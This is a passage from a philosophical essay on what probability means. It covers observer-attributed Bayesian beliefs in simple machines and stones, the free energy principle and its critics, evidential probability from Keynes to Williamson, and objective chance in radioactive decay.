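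Under their definition, a machine resembles a person less when it receives an input it had ruled out. One of their example machines has three states. An observer reads the first as indifferent between two hypotheses and each of the others as certain of one of them, and under the model every input shows which hypothesis is true. When the machine is certain of the first hypothesis, it gives an input pointing to the second a probability of 0. If that input arrives anyway, Bayes's rule would require dividing by 0, so it doesn't determine a new belief. The definition then lets the machine move to any state, even at random. A person who had been certain and was then contradicted would probably wonder whether she had misread the evidence or misunderstood the whole situation. Virgo and colleagues mention that a stricter definition could constrain what happens after such an input.

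### Doorstops and devices that slip

Every machine has at least a *trivial interpretation*, in which the map assigns the same belief to all its states and no input is relevant to the question. This interpretation is consistent because the belief never needs updating. A later study of control made use of the idea. In 1970, Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby claimed that anything that regulates a system well must be a model of it. Critics pointed to simple robots that do their jobs with no apparent model inside. In reply, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, prove that an observer can always interpret a successful regulator as *having* a model, though the model may be trivial.

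The beliefs in this theorem are sets of possibilities without probabilities. Suppose a heating system, once it is running properly, has its heater on only when the room is between 19 and 22 degrees, and off only when the room is between 21 and 25. An observer can read "on" as the belief that the room is between 19 and 22 degrees. As long as the system stays within these combinations of heater setting and temperature, the beliefs change as they should, given how the room behaves and what the sensor registers.

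The theorem also applies to a doorstop, which Virgo and colleagues treat as having a single state, existing. An observer can attribute to it the belief that the door is in a position from which it will stay open. The door does stay open, so the belief never needs to change. But the doorstop has no second state to which the observer could assign a different belief, so the interpretation is trivial however complicated the door is. Virgo and colleagues contrast the doorstop with a detective who eliminates suspects one by one. Her inner state changes with each clue, and so do the beliefs attributed to her.

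A machine with many states can still have only trivial interpretations. Suppose a machine has finitely many states and inputs, and any input has some probability of moving it from any state to any other. If the machine starts in any state and receives an input that the belief at that state doesn't rule out, Bayes's rule gives a single new belief. But the machine could have moved to any of its states, so the map has to assign this new belief to all of them, which makes the interpretation trivial.

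If the three-state machine could slip from any state to any other, whatever the input, it would lose its interesting interpretation, even if the chance of a slip were one in a billion. Real devices probably all slip occasionally, and both coin counters need dials that never run out of numbers. By this exact standard, a real counter or a brain may have no interesting interpretation. This is a stronger reason to doubt the demand for exact agreement with Bayes's rule than to doubt that counters and brains have beliefs. Virgo and colleagues expect that someone could write similar conditions for approximate updating, but they don't supply them.

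The result also depends on where the observer draws the line between the device and its inputs. Suppose a knock on the case makes the device slip. If the observer counts the knock as a further input, and uses a model that gives knocks a probability of 0, the device may move anywhere after a knock without breaking the rule. The interesting interpretation is then possible again, although the device has not changed.

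### A stone that tracks the air

The doorstop's interpretation is trivial because its description leaves out everything about it that varies. A real doorstop has a temperature, and taking that as its state changes the outcome. Neither paper by Virgo and colleagues considers such a case, so what follows applies their definition but isn't their result.

Suppose the temperature of an idealised stone moves halfway to the measured air temperature each hour. If the stone is at 10 degrees and the thermometer shows 16, the stone will be at 13 an hour later. The *Kalman filter* is a standard engineering method for tracking a changing quantity, such as an aircraft's position, from inaccurate measurements. At each step it moves its estimate part of the way towards the new measurement, and the *gain* is the fraction of the way it moves. Over time the gain settles to a constant value, so the stone behaves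 like a steady filter with a gain of 0.5.

To turn this into an interpretation, the observer supposes that the true air temperature drifts at random from hour to hour and that each measurement has a random error. Let the hourly drift have a variance (average squared deviation) of 1 and the measurement error a variance of 2. The map assigns to a stone at 10 degrees a bell-shaped distribution over the true air temperature, with mean 10 and variance 1. An hour's drift raises the variance to 2, the same as that of the measurement error. Bayes's rule therefore gives equal weight to the mean of 10 and the new measurement of 16, and the result has mean 13 and variance 1. The map assigns this same belief to a stone at 13 degrees, so the interpretation is consistent. It is also nontrivial, because the belief changes whenever the stone's temperature does.

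A gain of 0.5 requires the drift variance to be half the error variance, but this is no great coincidence. For a stone that moves any fixed fraction g of the way, the observer can choose variances so that

drift variance / error variance = g²/(1 − g).

A larger stone that moves only a tenth of the way each hour needs a ratio of 1 to 90. We can therefore interpret every ideal stone of this kind as a Bayesian reasoner about the weather.

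The stone's warming and cooling determine only the ratio of the two variances, not their size. With variances of 100 and 200 instead of 1 and 2, it would warm and cool in exactly the same way, but its belief at 13 degrees would have a variance of 100. It would then give a probability of about 42% to a true air temperature above 15 degrees, instead of about 2%. A person would pay very different prices for a ticket on the temperature exceeding 15 degrees, depending on which of these opinions they held. Because the stone doesn't bet, an observer can't use prices to find out which opinion it has.

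A real stone fits this description only approximately. Its surface warms before its core, so no single number describes its state, and sunshine and rain affect it as well as the air. Even if it had a single temperature, small random disturbances would spoil the exact match. If it starts at 10 degrees and the measurement is 16, it might finish the hour at 12.9 or 13.1. The map assigns different beliefs to these temperatures, but Bayes's rule allows only one.

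The model is also poor, because the air temperature doesn't simply drift; it rises most mornings and falls most evenings. A person keeping records would soon notice the pattern and revise her assumptions, but a stone that had spent a thousand years in the same field would still respond to the dawn as it did on the first day. This limits what the stone could be said to have learned. It doesn't prove that the stone has no beliefs, since Virgo and colleagues allow beliefs to be consistent and wrong. A more elaborate machine could also keep count of the hours to follow the daily pattern.

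Requiring goals and actions as well as beliefs doesn't seem to exclude the stone. Biehl and Virgo say that a reasoner with no goals isn't yet an agent. They define an agent as a system whose outputs are the best ones for some goal, according to the beliefs that an observer attributes to it. The goal, like the beliefs, is part of the observer's interpretation and doesn't need a physical realisation. If we extend their definition to continuous quantities, the stone seems to meet it. An observer can take the stone's output to be its own temperature, and its goal to be to minimise the average squared difference between that output and the true air temperature. The best output is then the mean of the stone's belief, which is the temperature it has. As with Dennett's lectern, the observer has chosen a goal that the stone already achieves.

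### The free energy principle

The neuroscientist Karl Friston and his colleagues use a different method to read beliefs from inner states, and apply it to far more systems. According to their *free energy principle*, an observer can describe any system with a suitable boundary as inferring the state of its surroundings (Friston 2019, *A free energy principle for a particular physics*).

A house in winter illustrates what counts as a suitable boundary. The indoor temperature is the internal state and the outdoor temperature is the external state. The outdoors acts on the outer surface of the wall, which is the *sensory* state, and the indoors acts on the inner surface, which is the *active* state. The two surfaces form a *Markov blanket* if, once we know both their temperatures, the indoor temperature gives us no further information about the outdoor temperature.

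Suppose that when the outer surface is at 8 degrees and the inner one at 16, the most likely indoor temperature is 18 and the outdoor temperature has a probability distribution centered around 6. An observer can then treat an indoor temperature of 18 as encoding the belief that it is about 6 degrees outside. The *free energy* is the sum of two numbers. One measures how improbable the present state of the boundary is, and the other how far the encoded belief is from the correct distribution for the external state, given the boundary. The second number is 0 when the belief matches that distribution exactly and positive otherwise. Proponents argue that internal states change, at least on average, in the direction that lowers free energy, and so as if the system were improving its beliefs.

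Proponents of the free energy principle don't present it as a discovery about what stones or houses think. *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2022) calls it "(almost) tautological" and compares it to the principle of least action in physics, from which no one could learn how to throw a ball. It becomes testable only when someone adds a specific model of a specific thing. *On Bayesian Mechanics* (Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and colleagues, 2023) uses "belief" only to mean a probability distribution in the statistician's sense, not a belief with content that could be true or false. It applies the principle to stones, at least over some stretch of time, and holds that the principle can't be used to determine where life or consciousness begins. Anyone who concluded that stones hold personal probabilities would therefore be using "belief"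 in two senses, because the principle attributes a distribution to the stone, whereas a personal probability also requires something that expects the outcome.

### Whether the boundary exists

Critics have questioned whether the free energy principle, even as mathematics, is as general as its proponents suggested. In *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021) tested it on linear systems with weak connections and random noise, which are about the simplest systems for which it could hold. They found that only a narrow range of these systems meet its conditions.

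The wall of the house is a physical barrier, but it is not necessarily a Markov blanket. All the heat that reaches the room comes through the wall, yet the wall's present temperature may still not separate indoors from outdoors statistically. The room keeps some warmth from earlier in the day, which is a clue to how warm it is outside now. The principle also restricts the circulating currents that keep a system out of equilibrium. Aguilera and colleagues found that this restriction in effect requires a system and its surroundings to influence each other symmetrically. The weather affects a house far more than the house affects the weather, and they expect living things to have similarly lopsided relations with their environments.

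Their second criticism is that the principle describes the average rate at which a state changes, over all the occasions when the boundary is in a given condition. In the house, the wall may pass through the same temperatures in the morning, when the air outside is warming, and in the evening, when it is cooling. The average rate of change could then be close to 0, even though the outside temperature was changing each time. Aguilera and colleagues give a mathematical example in which a system spirals towards a resting point while the average flow points away from it. So even where the boundary exists, a system that lowers its free energy on average may not behave as if it were making inferences.

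Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2020) had already narrowed the claim in *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle*, in answer to counterexamples by Biehl and two co-authors. They said that the principle applies only to blankets that arise because the parts of a system are sparsely connected, and that early versions hadn't made this explicit. Aguilera and colleagues showed that sparse connections don't guarantee a blanket. Heins and Da Costa (2022), in *Sparse coupling and Markov blankets*, concede the point and derive the extra conditions under which a blanket does follow. They suggest that these conditions may be common in large systems whose parts affect only their neighbours, because the terms that would break the separation then tend to vanish as the number of parts grows. They leave open whether real systems are like this, as a question for future work.

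Critics and defenders, including Aguilera and Heins, then examined the matter together in *Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium* (Aguilera, Poc-López and colleagues, 2022). They studied a pair of linked chaotic systems and a network of interacting two-state units, and found that sparse connections did not guarantee a blanket in either. In the network, states further from equilibrium also tended to be further from having a blanket. This is a problem for using the principle in biology, since living things stay far from equilibrium.

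A newer version of the principle avoids some of these difficulties by considering whole histories. *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2022) drops the assumption that a system has a steady pattern of behaviour. The boundary has to separate the history of the internal states from that of the external ones, which is easier to satisfy in the house. If we know how warm both surfaces of the wall have been all day, the warmth left in the room from the morning gives us no further clue to the weather. However, the internal states are certain to follow the path that encodes the belief only when random disturbances are negligible. Otherwise they will stray from it, as the real stone strayed from the Kalman filter.

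The same paper sorts things into kinds. Some have no active states, so they don't act on their surroundings. In "strange" things, the active states influence the internal ones only through the senses, so an observer can read the system as inferring its own actions as well as the outside world. The paper suggests that only strange things may be suitable for describing sentient behaviour. The distinction is a real one about how a system is connected, and it would probably exclude most stones, but it still concerns what the system appears to be doing.

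In the free energy principle, the model also comes from the system's actual surroundings, while Virgo and colleagues let the observer choose a model that doesn't match those surroundings. Their approach is better suited to personal probabilities on this point, because people can be badly mistaken about how the world works. Virgo and colleagues don't know whether the free energy principle could be restated with a consistency condition like theirs.

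### What the observer has to supply

When the coin counter moves from 2 to 3, its physical state changes. Regardless of anyone's opinion, the pattern of these changes fits a choice between biases of 0.7 and 0.3 and doesn't fit a choice between 0.7 and 0.5. But the belief also depends on the observer. In their 2025 paper, Virgo and colleagues write that the attributed beliefs "belong to the observer as much as to the agent itself". The observer decides where the system ends, what it is trying to do, and how to interpret it as doing that.

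They suggest some ways to reduce the observer's part. One could study all the possible interpretations together, find a measure that ranks them, or argue from biology that some are more fundamental. The biological argument is the most promising for separating animals from stones. Suppose the goal is to go on existing. A stone survives at any ordinary temperature, whatever the ordinary temperature of the air, so the largest set of safe combinations pairs every such stone temperature with every such air temperature. Whatever the stone's state, the belief attributed to it is that the air might be at any ordinary temperature. A lizard, however, will die if it stays in the open when the air is too hot. If it survives by moving to the shade in time, an observer can read the state in which it stays out as the belief that the heat isn't yet dangerous. Its beliefs vary with its inner state because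 its survival depends on the match between that state and its surroundings. This gives a reason to prefer one kind of interpretation, but someone still has to justify using survival as the standard, and the theorem provides only sets of possibilities, not degrees of belief.

These attributed beliefs also differ from a person's in that they can't be incoherent, because an interpretation map assigns a probability distribution to every state, and a distribution obeys the addition rule by definition. If the stone failed to warm as Bayes's rule requires, we would conclude that it had a different interpretation, or only a trivial one, not that it had made a mistake. The rain bettor's original two prices did conflict, so no map of this kind can represent degrees of belief like hers. A map could instead assign each state a pair of prices that were allowed to conflict, but the observer would then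 need a reason to think that the conflict was in the system, since another map might remove it. We have such a reason with the bettor, because we can show her both prices and she will agree that they are hers.

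## Probability as what the evidence supports, whoever holds it

All the views so far assume that a probability has a holder, such as a person, an ant or a stone. Another tradition does without one. On this view, the statement that the barometer has fallen supports, to a certain degree, the statement that it will rain, much as premises support a conclusion in logic. Someone whose opinion doesn't match that degree has made a mistake in reasoning. An *evidential probability* is the degree to which a body of evidence supports a claim, whoever has the evidence.

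### A relation between statements

Keynes, in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), took probability to be a logical relation between a conclusion and the evidence for it. He held that a statement is probable only relative to certain evidence, just as a place is distant only relative to another place. Two people with different evidence can therefore both be right to give rain different probabilities, without probability being a matter of opinion.

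Keynes didn't think the relation always had a numerical value. He imagined someone deciding whether to take an umbrella when the barometer is high but the clouds are black. Rain might then be neither more likely than no rain, nor less likely, nor equally likely, and it would be sensible to stop deliberating and decide on a whim. Ramsey had a more basic doubt because he couldn't perceive these relations at all. He thought nobody could say with confidence what probability "this is red" gives to "that is blue", although such simple statements should be the easiest to compare.

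Rudolf Carnap tried to calculate the relation. In *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), he gave a weight m to each complete description of a small imaginary world, and defined the support that evidence e gives to a hypothesis h as

m(h and e) / m(e).

Suppose the world consists of three balls, each red or white, so there are eight possible descriptions. If each description has a weight of 1/8, then after two red balls the probability that the third is red is (1/8)/(2/8) = 1/2, the same as before we saw any. Carnap preferred to give equal weight to each possible *number* of red balls, from none to three, and then divide each weight equally among the arrangements with that number. "Red, red, red" gets 1/4, while "red, red, white" gets only 1/12, because it is one of three arrangements with two red balls. The probability that the third ball is red is now (1/4)/(1/4 + 1/12) = 3/4, the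 same value the formula for the two-dial coin counter gives after two heads.

The second weighting is more sensible, but logic alone doesn't rule out the first. By 1952 Carnap had described a continuum of methods. At one end, the first two balls make no difference to the probability that the third is red, and at the other, two red balls make a third certain. He treated picking a method as a choice. Once someone has chosen, the probability can be calculated without reference to anyone's beliefs, but a personalist will ask what justified the choice.

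### A robot with no opinions

The physicist Edwin Jaynes held in *Prior Probabilities* (1968) that two people with the same relevant information should assign the same probability, and he criticised personalists for allowing many different answers. He thought an engineer's opinion about whether a machine will last deserves respect if it rests on her calculations of stress and wear, but that a statistician should then use the calculations and leave out the opinion. The rain bettor gave rain a probability of 0.60 and her neighbour gave it 0.45. If they knew the same things, Jaynes would conclude that at least one of them was wrong, even though both were coherent.

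In *Probability Theory*, Jaynes imagined a robot that reasons by fixed rules, so as to keep human psychology out of the theory. The robot can consider only statements with a definite meaning, such as whether Beethoven and Berlioz ever met, but not whether Beethoven's music is better. For Jaynes, a probability describes the state of knowledge of this robot, or of anyone else who has the same information and reasons by the same rules.

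Since the robot can't break its rules, the rules describe it as Maxwell's equations describe an electromagnetic field. The robot can calculate without a person, but the case for giving it these rules and not others appeals to people who can notice a mistake and want to correct it. Jaynes chose the rules because he thought that a rational person who discovered that she was violating one "would wish to revise their thinking". This is almost exactly Savage's test of how you would react if you noticed yourself violating a postulate.

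This doesn't make the robot's probabilities personal. We also rely on people to notice mistakes in arithmetic, and that doesn't make 7 + 5 = 12 a matter of opinion. But the comparison helps Jaynes only if his rules determine their answers as completely as arithmetic does.

### A die that averages 4.5

His best-known example comes from lectures he gave in 1962. Predictive Science Lab's *The Principle of Maximum Entropy for Discrete Random Variables* presents a version in which someone has tossed a die many times and tells us only that the average was 4.5, when a fair die would average about 3.5. We have to give a probability to each face on the next toss.

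Coherence requires the six probabilities to add up to 1. If we also take the report to mean that we should expect 4.5 on the next toss, then

p₁ + 2p₂ + 3p₃ + 4p₄ + 5p₅ + 6p₆ = 4.5.

Infinitely many sets of six numbers meet both conditions. The *maximum-entropy* rule is to choose the set with the largest entropy,

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … + p₆ log p₆),

which measures how evenly the probability is spread. The idea is to agree with the report and assume as little as possible beyond it. The solution has a simple form, in which each face is more probable than the one before by the same factor. A factor of about 1.449 gives the required average.

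| How the probabilities are set | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum entropy | 0.054 | 0.079 | 0.114 | 0.165 | 0.240 | 0.347 | 1.614 |
| Rising in a straight line | 0.024 | 0.081 | 0.138 | 0.195 | 0.252 | 0.310 | 1.595 |
| Every possible bias equally likely beforehand | 0.062 | 0.078 | 0.103 | 0.153 | 0.261 | 0.342 | 1.611 |

The straight line comes from Huijzer's *The principle of maximum entropy* (2020). The last row is what Bayes's rule gives someone who first spreads belief evenly over all the ways a die could be loaded, and then learns that this one averages 4.5 in the long run. A bettor could price her tickets by any of the three rows and be coherent. Frieden's *Dice, entropy, and likelihood* (1985) argued that Bayesian estimates for this die "depart radically" from maximum entropy. With the prior used in the last row, they differ from it by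 at most about 0.02. But any difference is awkward for someone who thinks the information determines the answer.

Jaynes supported his rule by counting sequences. In a long series of tosses, more sequences produce the maximum-entropy frequencies than any others that fit the average. In 1,000 tosses, tens of millions of times as many sequences fit the first row as fit the second. The count gives every sequence the same weight, as the first weighting of the three balls did, and it has the same drawback. On that weighting, a toss picked at random from those already made was a six with probability 0.347, but the next toss still has a probability of 1/6 of being a six, because the earlier tosses provide no information about it. To get 0.347 for the next toss, we also have to assume that it will be like the earlier ones. Most people would make that assumption, but the reported average doesn't contain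 it. The last row corresponds to the second weighting, which gives each possible set of totals for the six faces the same weight. The difference between the two rows is therefore another case of the choice that Carnap faced.

A probability can be right on the evidence and still be a bad guide to what happens. A die that shows only fours and fives, equally often, also averages 4.5, so the robot would give a six a probability of 0.347 even though no six would ever come up. Jaynes accepted this and thought a persistent mismatch was useful because it showed that some information was missing. His example was the method of the physicist J. Willard Gibbs, which amounted to maximising entropy. By 1900 it was giving wrong values for the heat capacities of materials. The missing information turned out to be that energy comes in discrete levels, which became part of quantum theory.

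The believer still has to decide what information to use. Jaynes made her responsible for including everything relevant, and admitted that the mathematics gives no way to check whether she has. His rules also accept only "testable" information, meaning a statement for which we can clearly tell whether any proposed set of probabilities agrees with it. The average of 4.5 is testable. Jaynes gave an example that isn't, in which someone called Jones was very pleased at the suggestion that a certain quantity might be above 100. If Jones is shrewd, his reaction is evidence about the quantity, but Jaynes knew of no way to put it into an equation. Much of what the rain bettor knows about the weather is probably untestable too, such as how the air feels and how worried the local farmers look. Somebody has to turn what she knows into numbers before the robot can take over from her.

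### The side of a square

Personalists object to the idea that information fixes a probability, because the same information can give different answers. Suppose we know only that the side of a square is between 0 and 1 metre, and we want the probability that it is less than half a metre. If we treat all possible lengths as equally likely, the probability is 1/2. But the side is less than half a metre exactly when the area is less than a quarter of a square metre, so if we instead treat all possible areas between 0 and 1 square metre as equally likely, the probability is 1/4.

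Both answers come from the same information and rule. A personalist can accept either answer and would object only to someone who held both at once. An objective Bayesian thinks the information should determine the probability, and so has to say which answer is right or explain why neither is.

Jaynes knew that an even spread of probability over one quantity is usually uneven over another. To decide which quantity to use, he asked which changes would leave us with the same problem. Suppose two observers time the same random process with watches that run at different speeds, and neither knows anything about how fast the process is. They are in the same state of knowledge, so they should start with the same probabilities for its rate. This requires a density proportional to 1 divided by the rate.

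If we are equally ignorant about the size of the square, the same reasoning gives a density proportional to 1 divided by the side. A side between 1 and 2 centimetres is then as probable as one between 10 and 20. This rule removes the conflict because it gives the same answer whether we work with lengths or with areas. But the probabilities don't add up to 1 unless we also set a smallest possible side. If that is 1 centimetre, the probability of a side under half a metre is log 50 / log 100, or about 0.85. If it is 1 millimetre, the probability is about 0.90. The problem doesn't specify the smallest side, so the answer depends on something outside the problem. It is also doubtful whether the reasoning applies here, because someone who knows that the side is at most a metre already knows something about its size.

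Jaynes could give a better reply, that the question is incomplete. He wrote that "complete initial ignorance" is too vague to yield definite probabilities, and he illustrated the point with an unlabelled jar of some chemical. One sample from it dissolves in water. If we started with an even spread over the proportion of samples that would dissolve, the probability that the next one will dissolve is only 2/3, although any chemist would be nearly certain of it. Jaynes argued that the even spread suits someone who already knows that both results are possible, as if she had seen one sample dissolve and another fail to. Someone who doesn't know even that might also call herself ignorant, but she has different information and should start with a distribution that puts far more weight near 0 and 1.

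People's evidence rarely comes with such a precise description, so I don't think the reply fully succeeds.

The bettor and her neighbour may agree on every barometer reading and still disagree about which changes would leave their problem the same. The square therefore counts against the claim that evidence always fixes a probability.

Evidence seems to rule out some probabilities that coherence allows. Suppose a lottery has 1,000 tickets, and someone who knows nothing to distinguish them gives ticket 17 a probability of 0.3 and divides the rest equally among the others. Her probabilities are coherent, so a strict personalist can't fault them. But if someone had numbered the tickets differently, she would have given the 0.3 to a different piece of paper, with no reason to favour either one. It is hard to believe that her evidence supports that.

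### Müller's complete record

The square is a problem partly because we know so little about it. Markus Müller avoids this difficulty by claiming that everything an agent has experienced determines one right probability assignment. In the letter of January 2016 that Fuchs and Stacey quote, he called the distinction between objective and personalist Bayesianism artificial. He accepted that different people may assign different probabilities, because each has a different past experience, x, which includes her name, her memories and the probabilities she has assigned before. But he thought x fixes the correct probability of any future experience, because "you only have what you have" and you must assign something.

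That reason is too weak to support the conclusion. A hungry person in a restaurant has to order something and has only her own tastes and memories to go on, but it doesn't follow that exactly one dish is right for her. Similarly, the bettor's complete history might explain why she gives rain a probability of 0.60, but that doesn't mean she ought to. Müller's standard would also do little to settle disagreements. Since x includes a person's name and memories, no two people have the same x, so the standard alone could never require the bettor and her neighbour to agree.

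Fuchs and Stacey reply that no agent ever has x, and they cite the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, who held that assigning a probability always involves a "leap of faith". If they mean that people can't survey all their own experience, they are right, but that doesn't refute Müller, because a standard can apply to someone who can't work out what it requires, just as the number 1,517 was already composite before the bettor found its factors.

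They may also mean that there is no complete record to survey. They suggest that the world itself may be unfinished, and ask why anyone's beliefs should then be complete. But this reply relies on a picture of reality that they present as tentative, and someone who doesn't share that picture has no reason to accept the reply.

Müller could also give up the complete record and ask what the agent's incomplete record supports. Fuchs and Stacey then need their further claim that the right assignment isn't unique even for a single agent. The incompleteness of the agent's record doesn't establish this, since an incomplete record might still support one definite probability. The square and the three rows for the die are better evidence for the claim.

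Müller makes concessions on both points in his later work. *Algorithmic idealism* (Müller, 2024) replaces the agent with a "self state", the pattern that someone is at a given moment, and proposes a law that gives the likelihood of each possible next state. This likelihood is how strongly you should expect that state to come next "if you knew your current self state". Müller grants that agents generally don't know their self state completely.

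In the simplest version of his theory, a self state is a string of 0s and 1s, and the next state adds one more digit. To find how likely a 1 is, we imagine feeding random instructions to a universal computer, which can run any program, and ask how likely it is to print a 1 after printing the string so far. Short programs come up by chance more often than long ones, so simple patterns tend to continue, and another 1 is very likely after a long run of 1s.

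But the probabilities depend on which universal computer we choose. As the run of 1s grows, the probability that the next digit is 1 approaches certainty on every computer, but for a short string the probabilities can differ sharply. Müller counts as predictions only the results that don't depend on this choice. He calls this version preliminary, and as it stands it doesn't supply the single correct probability for each x that he demanded in his letter.

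Müller's account also gives the believer a very small role. A self state can be the data on a hard disc or a rough digital description of the Earth, and the law applies to these in the same way as to a person. Müller compares the resulting likelihoods to objective chances, which would be features of the world whatever anyone believed. Although a hard disc has no beliefs, a person should base hers on these likelihoods.

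### An unread archive

Suppose a coastguard recorded the barometer reading every day in 1890, and his log has lain unread in an archive since he died. According to a letter in another box, the barometer was faulty that spring. A ship sank nearby in April, and we want to know the probability that it was raining at the time. Suppose also that the log alone supports rain to degree 0.8, but the log and letter together support it only to degree 0.5.

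On Keynes's view, both of these relations hold even if nobody ever opens either box, but neither number is *the* probability of rain. A historian who has read only the log should say 0.8, and one who has read both documents should say 0.5. If nobody has read anything, nothing determines which documents to count. Counting every fact wouldn't solve this, because one of the facts is whether it rained, and the probability would then be 0 or 1. Keynes compares probability with distance. The archive is some distance from every town whether or not anyone travels, but "How much further is it?" has no answer until someone is on the road. Similarly, relations of support may exist without anyone, but a probability that could guide someone depends on which evidence that person has.

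The philosopher Timothy Williamson has an account of what it is to have evidence. In *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), he identifies a person's evidence with what she knows. The evidential probability of a hypothesis for her is then

P(hypothesis given everything she knows),

where P measures how plausible hypotheses are before any investigation. On this account, the coastguard's log is not yet part of anyone's evidence. We do say that evidence can lie unread for a century, but we also call coal fuel while it is still underground, and may mean only that somebody could use it.

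Williamson's account requires a knower, but her degrees of belief need not match the probabilities. He argues that P isn't anyone's degrees of belief, even those of a perfectly rational being. Consider an example similar to his, "It is raining on the island, and nobody is confident that it is." Someone might know enough about the weather to support the first half strongly, without having thought about whether it is raining, and also know that nobody else has thought about the island. Her evidence then supports the whole statement. But if she became confident of the statement, its second half would be false. A statement can therefore be very probable on someone's evidence even though she could not be both confident of it and right.

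Williamson and the personalist also disagree about mistaken evidence, because only truths can be known. Suppose the rain bettor's barometer needle slips when the air pressure hasn't changed. She takes it as given that the pressure has fallen, and raises her probability for rain from 0.60 to 0.80. A personalist will say she updated correctly on what she took as given. For Williamson, she never knew that the pressure had fallen, so it was never part of her evidence. She knew at most that the needle had moved, and this may support rain less strongly. She can't tell that the needle slipped, and a personalist may object that advice she can't follow is no use to her. Williamson accepts that people are not always in a position to know what their evidence is.

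Knowing something requires much less ability than Savage's idealized person has. A dog that sees its owner pick up the lead presumably knows that the lead is in her hand, and a walk is probable given what the dog knows. That probability doesn't depend on the dog having expectations that vary in strength, so it doesn't give the dog a personal probability. A stone knows nothing, so it has no evidence, even if its temperature closely follows the air's.

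Williamson gives no formula for P and doesn't think he needs one to use the idea. If the bettor and her neighbour know exactly the same things and still disagree, giving rain probabilities of 0.60 and 0.45, he can say that at least one of them has misjudged the evidence, but he has no calculation to show which.

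## What a probability means when nobody exists to hold it

Physicists give probabilities to events that happened long before anyone could have expected them. Uranium-238 has a half-life of about 4.47 billion years, meaning that an atom of it has a probability of 1/2 of decaying within that time. Its probability of decaying within t billion years is

1 − (1/2)^(t/4.47),

which for one billion years comes to about 0.14. Imagine an atom of uranium-238 in a grain of dust that was drifting between the stars eight billion years ago, before there was an Earth or any life we know of. Most physicists would say that it had a 14% probability of decaying in the next billion years. If every probability is somebody's degree of belief, it is hard to see whose this one was.

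*At what time does a quantum experiment have a result?* (2017) justifies this kind of formula by appealing to large samples, in which the number of atoms that decay in a given time is proportional to the number present. For a single atom, the paper interprets the same fraction as the probability that the atom decays in that time. Both sides can accept the fact about samples, but they disagree about what the fraction means for a single atom with nobody near it.

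### The case for chance

Many philosophers would say that the 14% was nobody's, because it was a *chance*, a probability that belongs to the world whatever anyone believes. Brown and Ben Porath (2020), in *Everettian probabilities, the Deutsch-Wallace theorem and the Principal Principle*, quote several arguments for chance, though they are sceptical of it. Donald Gillies observed that textbooks list half-lives alongside atomic weights, and that physicists agree on the values without making or considering any bets. Tim Maudlin holds that the half-life of tritium, about 4,499 days, does not depend on whether anyone exists to know it. David Wallace adds that people can be wrong about a chance, as when someone takes a loaded die to be fair.

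Even the physicist David Mermin, who now defends QBism, was once drawn to this view. In 2011 he wrote that a free neutron's slightly less than even chance of decaying within ten minutes seemed to him as objective as its mass. In a footnote to *Annotated Interview with a QBist in the Making* (2013), he called this "a rare anti-QBist position".

Karl Popper proposed in the 1950s that a chance is a *propensity*, a physical tendency of a set-up to produce a certain result. On this view, the uranium atom in its dust grain had a real tendency to decay, and 14% measures the strength of that tendency. But even if propensities exist, some of our probabilities about the lifeless past must be something else. If a geologist finds a lead atom in a rock and thinks it 30% probable that it was uranium a billion years ago, she isn't describing a tendency in the lead, since nothing about the lead now can affect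 what it used to be. Bayes's rule lets us reason backwards from lead to uranium as easily as forwards, but tendencies only run forwards. The philosopher Paul Humphreys pressed this objection in 1985.

David Lewis started from the effect that chance should have on belief. His *Principal Principle*, published in 1980, can be written as

p(A, given that the chance of A is x, and given E) = x,

where p is a reasonable person's degree of belief and E is any *admissible* evidence. Someone who knows that the chance of decay is 14% should think £0.14 a fair price for a ticket that pays £1 if the atom decays. It makes no difference if she also learns that the atom has already lasted ten billion years. Evidence is inadmissible if it bears on the result in some way that bypasses the chance, as a reliable message from the future would.

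Lewis holds that chances belong to particular times. The atom's chance of decaying was 14% at the start of its billion years. If a trace in the dust now shows that it decayed, we should be nearly certain that it did, but its chance at the start was still 14%.

The Principal Principle doesn't explain what a chance is, so Lewis gave a separate account. He imagined a complete record of everything that ever happens, past and future. Under this account, the laws of nature are the statements that best summarise the record, balancing simplicity against informativeness and fit. Listing every decay separately would be accurate but far too long, while "each uranium-238 atom has a 14% chance of decaying in a billion years" is short and fits the record well. The chance is the number in the best summary. There can be chances even if the record contains no believers, although, as Brown and Ben Porath note,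 simplicity is a standard that we bring to the summary.

This account conflicted with Lewis's own Principal Principle. If the chance of decay is 14% per billion years, there is a tiny but positive chance that every uranium atom will decay within the next hour. If they all did, the best summary of the record might contain a different number, and the chance would never have been 14%. Someone certain that the chance is 14% should therefore rule out this mass decay, yet under the principle she should give it a small positive probability. Lewis revised the principle in 1994 to remove the conflict.

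### A belief held now about a world without us

Personalists answer that the 14% is a probability we hold now. Mermin (2018), in *Making Better Sense of Quantum Mechanics*, reports a complaint that quantum states were collapsing in the early universe, before there were physicists. He replies that this makes no more sense than saying that probability distributions were updating before there were statisticians. Someone today can, however, sensibly give a probability to an event of long ago and change it when she learns something new.

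Fuchs and Stacey hold that every quantum state is an agent's degree of belief, even the state of intergalactic hydrogen, which a critic had assumed QBists would exempt. On their view, if the agent who assigned that state vanished, the state would vanish too, but the hydrogen would remain. Weiss (2026) makes a similar distinction in *Redesigning Quantum Theory* when he says that quantum theory is no more "about" hydrogen atoms than probability theory is about dice. Both help people organise their beliefs about such things.

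On this answer, the past tense in "the atom had a 14% probability" is misleading. A volcanic eruption 200 million years ago can be surprising because it surprises geologists now, even though nobody was there at the time. Someone who believes in objective chance would instead compare probability to length. A dinosaur could be twelve metres long before anyone had thought of metres, because its length already had a definite ratio to other lengths. Personalists have to explain why a half-life seems much more like a length than a surprise. DeBrota and Stacey suggest that physicists hold some expectations so firmly that the numbers seem to come from nature.

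That may explain the feeling, but it doesn't explain how physicists seem to *measure* half-lives. Brown and Ben Porath report that measurements of carbon-14's half-life began in 1946, and that the results up to 1961 ranged from about 4,700 to 7,200 years. A recent estimate is 5,700 years, give or take 30. Physicists appear to have been converging on a value that existed before they measured it.

### De Finetti's theorem

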